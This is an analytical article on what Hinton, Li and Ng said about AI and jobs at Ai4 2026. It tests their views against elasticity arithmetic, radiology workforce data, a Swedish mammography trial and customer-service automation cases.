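# Fear, automation and jobs: what Hinton, Li and Ng said at Ai4 2026, and how it holds up

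## What Hinton, Li and Ng said at Ai4 2026

Ai4 is an annual conference of the artificial intelligence industry in Las Vegas. On 5 August 2026 three of the field's best-known researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, shared its main stage for a keynote discussion. A good part of it concerned work: which jobs AI will take over, which it will change, and how people ought to prepare. People have since credited the three with a joint claim, that fear and not automation is AI's biggest threat to jobs. (Automation means a machine doing a task that a person was paid to do.)

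The accounts of the keynote show Hinton, Li and Ng disagreeing, rather than making that claim together. WAV Group's *AI Legends*, a write-up by a consultancy to the property trade, has Hinton remarking drily, "It should be clear by now that we don't all agree." Li and Ng said that frightening talk about AI does harm, mostly to learners and lawmakers. Hinton said that people are right to worry about their jobs. None of the accounts has any of the three ranking fear against automation. Li and Ng came closest to the joint claim, but both accepted that AI will disrupt some work.

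### The session and the record of it

The organisers called the session "The Architects of Intelligence: A Historic Convergence", and Yun-Hee Kim, deputy editor of The Washington Post, moderated it. Ai4 (2026) reported in its closing press release that more than 12,000 people from 100 countries attended the three-day event at The Venetian, up from 8,000 the year before, and described the keynote as standing room only.

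Ai4 keeps its session recordings behind a paid membership, so anyone without one has to piece together the speakers' exact words. Vegas PBS's *The Future of AI*, a clip of about four minutes from an episode of the local programme Nevada Week dated 13 August, includes recordings of all three speakers. It plays short extracts from them one after another and leaves out the moderator's questions, so it is good evidence of what each person said but doesn't reliably show who was answering whom.

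The rest comes from written reports. The fullest is *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026), in the trade magazine R&D World. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs* is shorter but includes some remarks that Buntz leaves out. Their quotations sometimes differ by a few words, but they agree on the three positions.

### Who the speakers are, and what they have at stake

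Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks. These programs, which underlie today's AI, learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. He resigned from Google in 2023 and warned of the dangers of AI. The journalist Robert Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, describes revisiting Hinton's work after the resignation and seeing in it the source of his concern.

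Hinton had no AI company to run when he came to Las Vegas, which is one reason audiences give his warnings weight, but he did have forecasts to defend. In December 2025 he told CNN that AI could already replace call-centre jobs and would go on to replace many others. Quartz also quoted an article he wrote in Time, which forecast that AI would probably replace most jobs made up of mundane intellectual labour. He had therefore held his Ai4 position for months. Fortune (2023) quoted an older objection from Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, that he was skipping over harms AI was already doing "to worry about something farther off". Her objection doesn't fit his views on jobs well, since his main example is a job he thinks AI will do better very soon.

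Li is a computer scientist at Stanford. She created ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to train image-recognition programs and that played a large part in the AI boom of the 2010s. Her Stanford University profile, *Fei-Fei Li* (2026), lists her as a founding co-director of its Human-Centered AI Institute, as chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud in 2017 and 2018, and as co-founder and chief executive of World Labs. World Labs is a start-up that works on "spatial intelligence", roughly the ability of software to model and reason about three-dimensional space. Li therefore spoke at Ai4 both as a respected scientist and as the head of a company that sells AI. On 29 September, about eight weeks after the keynote, the chip maker AMD announced that it would buy World Labs. An article on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), gives the price as $8.2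 billion in shares and Li's new post as AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist.

Ng co-founded Coursera, a platform for online courses, and founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build and use AI. Before that, he helped start Google Brain, Google's research group for neural networks. He and Hinton disagreed on stage about how much he had led it. According to WAV Group, Hinton interrupted to say that Ng had given the project one day a week and later left, and Ng gave his own version of events.

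Ng's business depends on people believing that learning is worthwhile. A student who thinks AI will soon make every skill worthless will not sign up for a course, which gives Ng a reason to dislike gloomy forecasts. But a worker who fears losing a job is also a likely customer for a course on AI. Ng's business interests therefore make it likely that he will tell people to study AI, but they are a much weaker guide to how large he will say the danger is.

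### Hinton: the worker with nowhere to go

"Someone who works in a call center, that's a job that's not safe," Hinton says in the Vegas PBS clip. He allows that AI may not do the job better today, but says it will very soon, and that it will actually know the answer to the caller's question. He asks what the people who work there are going to do. He says they typically don't have much education, and "Any job you could retrain them for, AI will be able to do."

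The argument depends on that last sentence. Economists call it displacement when people lose a job, or the chance of getting one, because a machine does the work. People are usually reassured that displaced workers find other work, and Hinton does not deny that they have in the past. His comparison, as Buntz quotes it, is that "many jobs will go the way of ditch diggers when backhoes came along" (a backhoe is a mechanical digger). The diggers lost that work, but manual labourers could still move into office and service jobs, because machines had replaced muscle but not routine thinking. Once AI does the routine thinking too, it is hard to say what work people could move to next. In *The Human Context Advantage*, Bonnie Chase, who attended the conference, took this to be his main worry.

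He limited his claim to routine intellectual labour, giving paralegals as a second example. Short summaries tend to omit his exception for work where demand is elastic, meaning that the quantity people buy responds strongly to price. According to The Current, he said that if doctors and nurses become much more efficient, society will simply consume more health care. People do not want more calls to a call centre in the same way, so the same gain in efficiency there is likely to mean fewer workers.

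The health care exception might not last. Asked whether AI had already passed human intelligence, Hinton said that it had not yet done so in everything, that it would within "the next few to 20 years", and then that it would probably take less. If he is right, growing demand for health care need not mean more nurses, because machines could meet the extra demand too. The accounts do not report him drawing this conclusion, but it follows from his two statements, and it makes his long-run view much darker than his remark about hospitals.

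### Li: jobs as bundles of tasks

Li said that when people put "AI" and "jobs" side by side, they silently insert the word "replace" between them. She objected to this framing and blamed Silicon Valley for celebrating automation without nuance. She prefers to start from tasks, the individual activities within a job. "Every existing job I can think of is composed of multiple tasks," Buntz quotes her as saying, and she named nurses, teachers, artists and journalists. She drew the nursing example from the long stretches she has spent in hospitals with her elderly parents. An AI that helped with patients' charts or checked orders for medicines would help a nurse greatly and leave the rest of a complicated job unchanged.

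In Chase's account, Li also said that AI takes over some tasks within a job, leaves some alone, and frees time for others by speeding up the tedious parts. She expected some whole jobs to change, some new ones to appear, and some to disappear, so the joint claim has to be read alongside her view that some displacement will happen.

The task view describes work well, but it can't be used on its own to predict how many people will have jobs. If ten people each spend half the day on tasks that AI can take over, the remaining work is enough for only five, unless customers want more of it or the employer finds the ten something else to do. The number of jobs therefore depends on demand, which was Hinton's point about hospitals and call centres, and on what employers choose. The two speakers are closer on this than the staging of the debate suggested.

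Li seems to have seen the gap herself. According to several reports, which word it slightly differently, she warned that higher productivity does not by itself bring shared prosperity. Kenneth Washington, who wrote up the session for the Black Engineer website, puts her call for a "soft landing" at the centre of her message. The phrase suggests that she expects disruption, which she wants to soften through education, training for workers, and investment in the communities that stand to lose most.

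Li returned to the word "replace" in a podcast interview recorded before the AMD deal. In the Chinese text that 凤凰网 published in October, she says that hearing the word attached to AI makes her uncomfortable. She says people should think of AI as strengthening human beings, then adds that this is at least what she hopes it will be. Much of what Li says about jobs concerns how people should build and use AI, so treating it as a forecast overstates her optimism.

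### Ng: the "job apocalypse"

Ng was the most hopeful of the three, and the only one who argued mainly from current labour-market evidence. In the Vegas PBS clip he said one of the things he worries about is the "job apocalypse" scenario, in which AI is so powerful that it will "wipe out 50% of all jobs". His counterexample was software engineering, which should be feeling the effects first because AI is very good at writing code. He said job postings there were up and employers could not find enough skilled engineers. He granted that companies were laying people off and naming AI as the reason, but cited a survey, described to him by a chief executive, in which AI had replaced only 1.4% of the people laid off.

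The scenario he attacked goes further than the best-known forecast of this kind. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Half of those jobs is far fewer than half of all jobs. Evidence that AI has not caused mass layoffs so far already counts against the larger version. It counts less against Amodei's forecast, which runs until 2030, and hardly at all against Hinton's, which concerns what happens when the systems get better.

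Ng also said he expects AI to broaden jobs. "We're not laying off marketing coordinators," The Current quotes him as saying. With AI doing the repetitive parts, the coordinator takes on more and becomes "a full-cycle marketer". Developers likewise spend less time typing code and more time designing systems, and someone who used to handle one narrow layer of a program can now handle most of it. This is good for the person whose job grows, but what happens to the specialists who used to do the other parts depends, again, on whether there is more marketing and software work to do.

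All this rests on a judgement about how long people will keep an advantage over AI. Ng called that advantage context, by which he meant decades of conversations and knowledge of a business, its customers and its history that no AI system has. When a model brainstorms, he said, it produces one or two decent ideas among several ridiculous ones, and the user can immediately tell which are which. Buntz reports Ng as saying that he sees no plausible way for AI to close that gap for many decades.

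Ng and Hinton disagree more about how long people will keep an advantage over AI than about tasks or retraining. Ng's advice to learn new skills is sound if people keep a decisive advantage for many decades, because a worker whose routine tasks go to AI will have something else to offer. If AI is better than people at everything within twenty years, new skills will help only for a while. Neither man gave much evidence for his date. Ng based his on what present models lack, and his brainstorming example is weak evidence for a claim about decades. Chase, who liked the idea of the context advantage very much, is director of product marketing at Vespa.ai, whose software gives AI models a firm's own records and business rules. If such products work as advertised, the advantage will shrink as firms buy them. Hinton's range is so wide that almost any outcome would fit it, but he rightly doesn't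 assume that AI systems will stay as they are.

### What they said about fear

Li's remarks are the most likely source of the joint claim. She said that "Fear does not help people learn" and "Fear does not help policymakers make rational policy." Buntz reports both sentences as part of Li's case for the soft landing. Li went on to say that taking away people's agency makes the upheaval in work worse. In her telling, fear gets in the way of dealing with it. In the Vegas PBS clip, she calls both extremes, "doomerism" and "total utopian talk," unhelpful, and says that AI will do harm if people do not use it in the right way.

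Ng's objection had two parts. He said that the story of an all-powerful AI "sends demotivating messages", and told of students who had written to him feeling demotivated. He also accused leading AI companies of spreading fear to win laws against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That accusation is mostly about competition between companies and talk of catastrophe, and has little to do with whether a call centre will need its staff.

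Hinton, by contrast, said that people are right to worry about jobs and that, more generally, AI could cause problems unless people worry about its dangers now. He treated worry as a step towards precaution, whereas Li and Ng were talking about worry that stops people from acting. Both happen, and which matters more depends on what the worried person can do. Encouragement might help a student who gives up on writing because a chatbot writes well. But if Hinton is right that call-centre workers cannot retrain for work that AI can't do, encouragement would do little for them, and they have good reason to want politicians to worry.

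WAV Group's account comes closest to the joint claim. Its closing paragraphs say that Ng worries more about what fear could prevent people from accomplishing. That line is the writer's own summary, describes only one of the three speakers, and does not mention jobs.

### Education, and a headline five years ahead

Hinton, Li and Ng all expected AI to change nearly every industry, Washington reports, and none called it harmless. The Current identifies education as their common ground and as the factor that will determine whether AI benefits society.

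All three agreed on the importance of education, but for different reasons. Li spoke about motivation, and said that even the best teacher or book achieves nothing with a learner who has stopped wanting to learn. Ng complained that Silicon Valley works on accelerating AI and neglects what he called accelerating human development. Hinton spoke about children, and said an AI tutor could follow one child's interests, while a classroom teacher has to say the same thing to twenty or thirty. He did not take back what he had said about adults in call centres. He was hopeful about AI as a teacher but doubted that teaching would rescue the people whose work AI takes, so the three did not all agree that education will protect jobs.

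Towards the end, the panelists were asked to imagine a headline about AI five years from now, according to WAV Group's report, which gives the question and all three answers. None of the accounts has anyone on stage saying "five to six" years. Li hoped to read that AI had helped the world eradicate illiteracy, though she did not predict that it would.

Ng hoped that AI would by then be so ordinary that headlines would no longer mention it and would instead be about cured cancers, cleaner water, safer food and better health care. Hinton described two futures instead of choosing one headline. In the good one, AI brings enormous productivity gains and something close to abundance. In the bad one, something goes seriously wrong, such as devastating cyberattacks by rogue AI or unemployment on a scale that tears at society. He did not call the bad future inevitable, and he urged the audience to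 do everything possible to bring about the good one.

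## Nurses, doctors and radiologists: when cheaper work means more jobs

The same simple calculation applies to both of Hinton's cases, the hospital and the call centre, and it shows how much the health care case assumes. We can check that case against radiology, whose decline Hinton forecast ten years ago.

### The arithmetic of cheaper work

Suppose AI lets each worker produce A times as much as before, so that A = 2 means twice the output per worker. If wages are the only cost and the seller passes on the whole saving, the price falls to 1/A of its old level. How much more people then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, e. If that elasticity is constant, the quantity sold is proportional to the price raised to the power −e, so the lower price multiplies sales by A^e. Each unit, meanwhile, takes only 1/A as much labour as it did. Multiplying the two gives the change in employment:

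new employment ÷ old employment = A^e × (1/A) = A^(e−1)

For example, a business with 100 workers might double their productivity and halve its price. If the elasticity e is 0.5, it sells only 41% more, and 71 workers can meet demand. If e is 1.5, it sells 2.8 times as much and needs 141 workers. If e is exactly 1, sales double and all 100 workers stay.

Hinton had made the same point about doctors earlier on a podcast, where he said health care jobs are "much more elastic" and that with doctors five times as efficient "we could all have five times as much health care" (Fortune, 2025). In the formula, five times the efficiency and five times the quantity mean an elasticity of 1, so the number of doctors stays the same. Cheaper medicine would create jobs for doctors only if people wanted more than five times as much of it.

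The result also depends on three assumptions, none of which fits health care well. The first is that wages are the only cost, but hospitals also pay for buildings, scanners and drugs. If wages are half the cost, doubling productivity cuts the price by only a quarter, and even with an elasticity of 1.5, the number of workers falls from 100 to 77. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 for all 100 to keep their jobs.

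The second assumption is that the seller passes on the saving. If a hospital or its software supplier keeps the money, the price stays the same, nobody buys more, and doubled productivity halves the workforce. Patients seldom pay the full price of care, because an insurer or the state covers most of it. Cheaper scans may therefore lead to more scans mainly because queues get shorter or the payer agrees to fund more of them.

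The third assumption, that people still do the work, matters most for Hinton's longer forecast. With an elasticity above 1, the formula implies that jobs increase without limit as workers become more productive. That makes sense only while each scan or consultation still takes some human time. Employment in an occupation could rise for years as its tools improve and then fall sharply once the tools can work without a user, so strong hiring today is poor evidence against a later fall.

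### What happens to the rest of the job

Li's task view of jobs helps show how large A can get. Suppose, for illustration, that charting and checking drug orders take up a quarter of a nurse's shift. If AI did all of both, the nurse could look after at most a third more patients, because the rest of the work would still take as long per patient. In general, automating a share s of working time raises output per worker to at most 1/(1−s) times its old level.

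The remaining tasks can become more valuable. Patients need both charting and bedside care, and if charting drops from 15 minutes of a nurse's hour to almost none, the nurse can spend nearly the full hour on care instead of 45 minutes. A hospital with patients waiting then has good reason to hire more nurses, or to pay more to keep them, but one with no one waiting could provide the same care with about a quarter fewer nurses.

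Pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI does the paperwork and nurses still make the difficult judgements, experienced nurses become scarcer relative to the work, and their pay may rise. But pay may fall, even as the number of jobs rises, if AI makes those judgements and the remaining work can be learned in a few weeks, because many more people could then do the job.

Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies doctors' labour markets, applied the task argument to medicine in an interview for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). When AI automates one or two of a doctor's many tasks, he said, "you just expand the time you spend on the other tasks." He compared this with accountants, who moved into advisory work after spreadsheets took over their routine calculations. This assumes doctors have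 other useful work to fill the freed hours. He added that the job won't go away until AI can do all of its tasks, but an occupation can lose half its members and still survive.

Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, has extended the argument to neighbouring jobs. According to Fortune (2026), he said that hospitals with long backlogs can admit more patients once AI speeds up the reading of scans, and so need more nurses and more radiologists. Huang has a financial interest in the spread of AI, but his claim about nurses holds if the backlog is real. Faster scan-reading doesn't speed up nursing, so more patients need proportionally more of it. The effect on demand for radiologists could go either way, because there would be more scans but each would take less time.

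### "Stop training radiologists"

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, and some also perform image-guided procedures. In 2016 Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that Hinton compared a working radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff but not yet looked down.

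The economist Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. The forecast, that AI would take over the task of diagnosis from images, was within Hinton's expertise. The advice to stop training radiologists also depended on matters outside it.

Hinton has since accepted part of the criticism. The journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him about it in a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Hinton said he had been talking only about interpreting images, and had never meant that radiologists would have no other work. He had expected AI to interpret most images within about five years, with radiologists checking the results. "I was wrong by about a factor of three", he said of the timing, partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. Thompson calculated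 that this would mean 2031, but Hinton laughed off the precision.

That explanation is a better defence of the forecast than of the advice. If radiologists still had to check images and counsel patients, hospitals would still need new ones, unless each could do the work of several. Training takes five or six years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton advised, they would have started to run short of newly qualified ones in about 2021.

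He was more accurate about what the software could do. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa cites CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology.

Models that score well on tests have often done worse in hospitals, though. Mousa found that a model's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply its training data. Most of the models she describes answer one question about one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. One radiologist told her of a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Her evidence runs only to 2025, and she expects models that handle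 many tasks at once to extend what AI can do.

### Radiologists ten years on

According to Herpfer, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts their average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and reports that 1,470 of the 7,469 job postings in May 2026 had been open for more than 60 days. Mousa found that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites the official projection that radiologist employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

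The shortage extends to the people who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have. Employers there made about one hire for every four vacancies they advertised over the past year. Jones runs workforce programmes for a large hospital system that trains technologists, so he has a reason to stress the gap. But the figures fit Huang's argument, because AI that reads scans doesn't replace the technologists who position patients for them.

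Britain has better data, because every radiology department answers an annual survey. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortfall of consultants, the senior doctors in the specialty, at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts. The number of consultants rose by 4.3% in a year, while the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, rose by 9% in England over the latest financial year.

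A shortfall of this kind measures what doctors think patients need, but in a publicly funded service, extra demand creates permanent jobs only if budgets allow it. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze, double the previous year's share, while health services spent £362 million on overtime, temporary doctors and outside companies to get scans read. The College estimates that this sum would have paid for more than 3,000 consultants, which is more than the whole shortfall.

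### A trial that cut reading by 44%

The clearest evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' workload comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026). One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking anything suspicious.

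In an earlier analysis of the trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without, a 44% reduction. Gommers and colleagues found that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of people without cancer in both. Cancers that came to light between screenings were 12% less common with AI. This difference could easily be chance, since the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, though ecancer attributes it to AI. The trial did show that AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure, within the margin the researchers had set.

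With 44% fewer readings, each reading by a radiologist covers 1.79 times as many women, so the programme would have to screen 79% more women to keep the same number of readers busy. That is unlikely, because screening programmes invite women of set ages at set intervals, however cheap reading becomes. Unless the authorities widen the age range or invite women more often, the elasticity of demand is close to zero and the reading workload falls to 56% of what it was. Screening is therefore much closer to Hinton's call centre example than to the elastic demand he assumed for health care.

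The radiologists will probably keep their jobs anyway, because they have other scans waiting. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing them, since at least one still reads every mammogram. She said AI could free them for other clinical tasks and perhaps shorten waiting times. Clinics that already use only one reader per mammogram will save less work, because nearly all of the saving came from dropping the second reader. The 44% reduction is also in the number of readings, and the time saved may be smaller because the remaining readings may take longer than average.

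AI support also created some work after screening. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Each extra cancer detected means more tests and treatment. Sánchez also notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have done harm, so nobody yet knows how much of this extra care helps patients.

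Earlier software created extra work with much less benefit. Mousa describes a study of 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002, in which the seven that adopted computer-aided detection carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. From 2001, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists extra to use such software, and by 2010 they used it on about three-quarters of the country's mammograms.

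### Demand, rules and the mix of tasks

Radiologists' employment held up partly because demand for scans grew greatly. Much of that growth had causes other than lower prices, so it does not show that demand is elastic, or responsive to price. Issue Number One (2026) points to the ageing of the baby boomers, since older people use imaging at least twice as much as everyone else, and to doctors who order scans for fear of being sued. In England, the number of CT scans ordered by emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while attendance per head stayed level. The Royal College of Radiologists suspects that many of these scans were unnecessary.

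If productivity is multiplied by A and outside causes multiply demand by G, employment is multiplied by G × A^(e−1), where e is the elasticity of demand. If G is 1.5 and productivity doubles, employment rises slightly even when the elasticity is 0.5. The rising number of radiologists is therefore compatible with inelastic demand for their work, the same kind of demand that Hinton expects will lead to job losses in call centres.

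The switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s is a better test, because it made radiologists much faster. Mousa cites a Vancouver hospital where productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and by 98% for CT within a year. The usual wait for an emergency X-ray report fell from more than three days to about a day and a half. Imaging per insured American grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa found no layoffs of radiologists. Growth of 60% would more than offset a 27% gain in productivity, but not a 98% gain. This is a rough comparison between one Canadian hospital and a whole country, and the scanners also got faster. Still, it supports Hinton's view that people get more care when doctors can work faster.

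AI has not yet brought radiologists a gain of that size. Three-quarters of British departments use it, and 58% use it to help interpret images. Of the departments that use it for interpretation, only 13% told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had reduced their workload, while 15% said it had increased it and the rest saw no change. One radiologist said AI slows down the reading of stroke scans because it is often wrong and radiologists then have to explain why in their reports. Some of these tools were new, and their benefits may come later. But if AI has barely changed how much work a radiologist gets through, the past decade doesn't show how employment would respond if it did.

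Herpfer and Huang give much of the credit to the mix of tasks. If they were right about the years so far, radiologists would now be spending less of their time on scans. But British consultants still spend 48% of their time reporting on scans, which the College says is in line with earlier estimates. The mix of tasks will matter more if AI does take over reading scans. A consultant freed from all reporting could handle at most 1.92 times as much work. If demand kept growing at 5.9% a year, the recent British rate for complex scans, it would absorb that gain in about eleven years, or sooner if health services also filled their present shortfall. Many people would therefore lose their jobs if the change took three years, but perhaps nobody would if it took fifteen.

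The College counts 654 consultant radiologists who work mainly for teleradiology companies, which read scans sent by hospitals. They presumably spend much more of their time reading scans than other radiologists do, so AI that could report scans on its own would threaten their jobs first.

Rules and insurance help to explain why AI has saved so little labour. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for Americans on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor gives the final reading, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The FDA has much stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Mousa adds that many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm many patients. These rules mean that a person still spends some time on every scan, and Hinton's health care argument depends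 on that. They don't explain why the number of radiologists has grown. Most likely, rising demand added the jobs, while the rules and the software's poor performance outside tests stopped AI from taking them away.

How long the rules last may depend on whether a doctor's check improves the result. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical case in which AI finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%. He argued that the radiologist is still useful because people catch some of the nodules that the machine misses. But in a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group without prompts found 68%. Sánchez cites a trial of GPT-4, an AI model now several generations old, in which doctors scored 76% on written diagnostic cases with its help and 74% without it,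 while the model alone scored 92%.

For one diagnostic program, regulators and the manufacturer have already settled who takes responsibility. The FDA allows IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, to work without a doctor reading the image. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, compensates clinics for harm caused by the program's mistakes. According to Mousa, the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of such damage. If the photographs aren't good enough, the software must reject the case and refer the patient to a specialist.

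## Call centres and paralegals: the jobs Hinton says are going

Few call-centre workers have the protection that licensing rules and insurers give to radiologists. Some American states require a licence from staff who give customers information about insurance or finance, but most companies can hand a call to a machine whenever they like. That makes call centres a good place to look for fast displacement. Hinton's argument about them has three steps:

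1. AI will soon answer callers' questions better than staff do.
2. People won't want many more calls when each call gets cheaper, so companies will need fewer staff.
3. AI will also be able to do any job that those workers could retrain for.

The claims about quality and retraining are forecasts, but Hinton's remark in the Vegas PBS clip that call-centre workers typically don't have much education is an observation, and it is broadly right. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile, *Customer Service Representatives*, employers typically ask for a high school diploma and give two to four weeks of training, though some workers have degrees.

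The claim about demand is a reasonable assumption. Most callers pay nothing for the call, so the relevant cost is the company's. If support were cheaper, a company might shorten its queues or open at night, which would bring in some calls that people now give up on. But people mostly ring because something has gone wrong, and cheaper support wouldn't make that happen more often. If AI does give the right answer, people may ring less because they won't have to ring twice.

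### Agents with an AI assistant

The best-known evidence on AI in customer support is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software. This Li is Danielle Li, an economist at MIT. An AI assistant followed each agent's chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting, and compare each agent's record before and after getting it. Anything that affected the whole company at once, such as a buggy product release, would show up in both groups and cancel out. This design is weaker than a full randomised trial because managers set most of the order in which agents got the assistant.

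Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better. In the 2023 version of the paper, which used slightly different data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14% and a gain of 34% for novices and low-skilled workers. The most experienced and skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work slipped a little. This is probably because the assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations, so its suggestions helped beginners but were mostly familiar to those agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that customers were more pleasant and that fewer agents quit.

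That assistant used an early version of GPT-3, and most of the agents got it in late 2020 or early 2021, so the 15% is a poor guide to what current systems can do. A more recent experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba is relevant to Hinton's remark that AI will know the answer to the caller's question. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that agents who had AI help identified the customer's problem sooner, finished chats faster and got better ratings. But customers came back within three days just as often as before, which suggests that no more of their problems were being solved. The AI also disrupted the way the best agents worked.

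At both companies, a person still handled the chat. The results show that AI makes weak agents better, but they don't show that AI alone does better than the staff.

### From output per agent to number of agents

As in hospitals, the effect on jobs depends on demand. If each agent resolves 15% more issues and the number of issues stays the same, a company that had 100 agents needs 87. But it could keep all 100 and use the spare time to shorten its queues or serve more customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured issues resolved per hour, and their result is compatible with any of these outcomes.

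The large gain for novices helps them keep up and makes the job more bearable. But it also makes experience less valuable to employers, who lose less when they replace a veteran with a cheaper recruit.

When AI handles whole conversations, the share of chats it takes is a misleading measure of the work it saves. Suppose it takes two-thirds of a company's chats, all easy ones averaging 4 minutes, and the rest average 12. The easy chats took up only 40% of the agents' time, so the agents still have 60% of the work, and it is the harder part. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects some companies to keep their own service centres for these harder enquiries, including refunds and questions about insurance cover.

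### Companies that tried it

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people again because it had focused too much on cost and the quality of service had suffered. He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 said it was doing the work of 853 agents, though people often describe the company as having given up on AI.

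Commonwealth Bank of Australia did reverse its decision. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were going up, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, accepted that it still needed the 45 jobs, and let the staff stay.

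The largest of these cases is Salesforce, an American software company. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that he had used AI agents to help cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so Benioff was also advertising. The company said it had moved hundreds of the staff to other work, but that is still a big reduction in support jobs.

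Cuts like that were unusual at the time. When the research firm Gartner surveyed customer-service leaders in late 2025, about one in five said they had reduced staff because of AI. More than half had kept staff numbers steady while serving more customers.

### Employment in the United States

Customer service jobs in the United States fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to official figures in the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects a loss of 141,800 customer service jobs from 2025 to 2035, the third-largest loss of any occupation. The one-year fall was nearly as large as the fall projected for the decade, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different data series and the annual survey pools three years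 of responses.

Jobs have fallen faster than in the previous official projection, which Contact Center Pipeline (2025), a trade magazine, quoted as a drop from about 2.8 million in 2024 to 2.7 million in 2034. The official count for 2025 was already down to 2,666,000.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections move slowly because of how it makes them. According to the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau assumes that technology will progress at about its historical rate, and adjusts for AI only where it has convincing evidence. It warns that if progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". Hinton predicts much faster progress, so a mild official projection is not evidence against him.

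It is harder to tell how much of the fall is due to AI. The Bureau's explanation starts with self-service systems, social media and mobile apps, all of which were taking over simple enquiries before chatbots got good. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the Bureau now also names advances in speech and language processing and AI. The site also says the Bureau puts customer service in its highest category of exposure to AI, meaning that AI could do or speed up a relatively large share of the tasks. But web developers are in that category too, and the Bureau projects that their numbers will grow by nearly 4%. The Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explicitly warns against reading exposure as an estimate of how many workers AI will replace.

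Data on pay and job postings fit a fall in companies' demand for agents better than a fall in the number of people who want the job. If workers were leaving for something better, employers would have to raise wages to keep them. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* finds that pay growth in customer service has stalled since May 2025. Job postings in the field are also about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings across the whole economy are above theirs.

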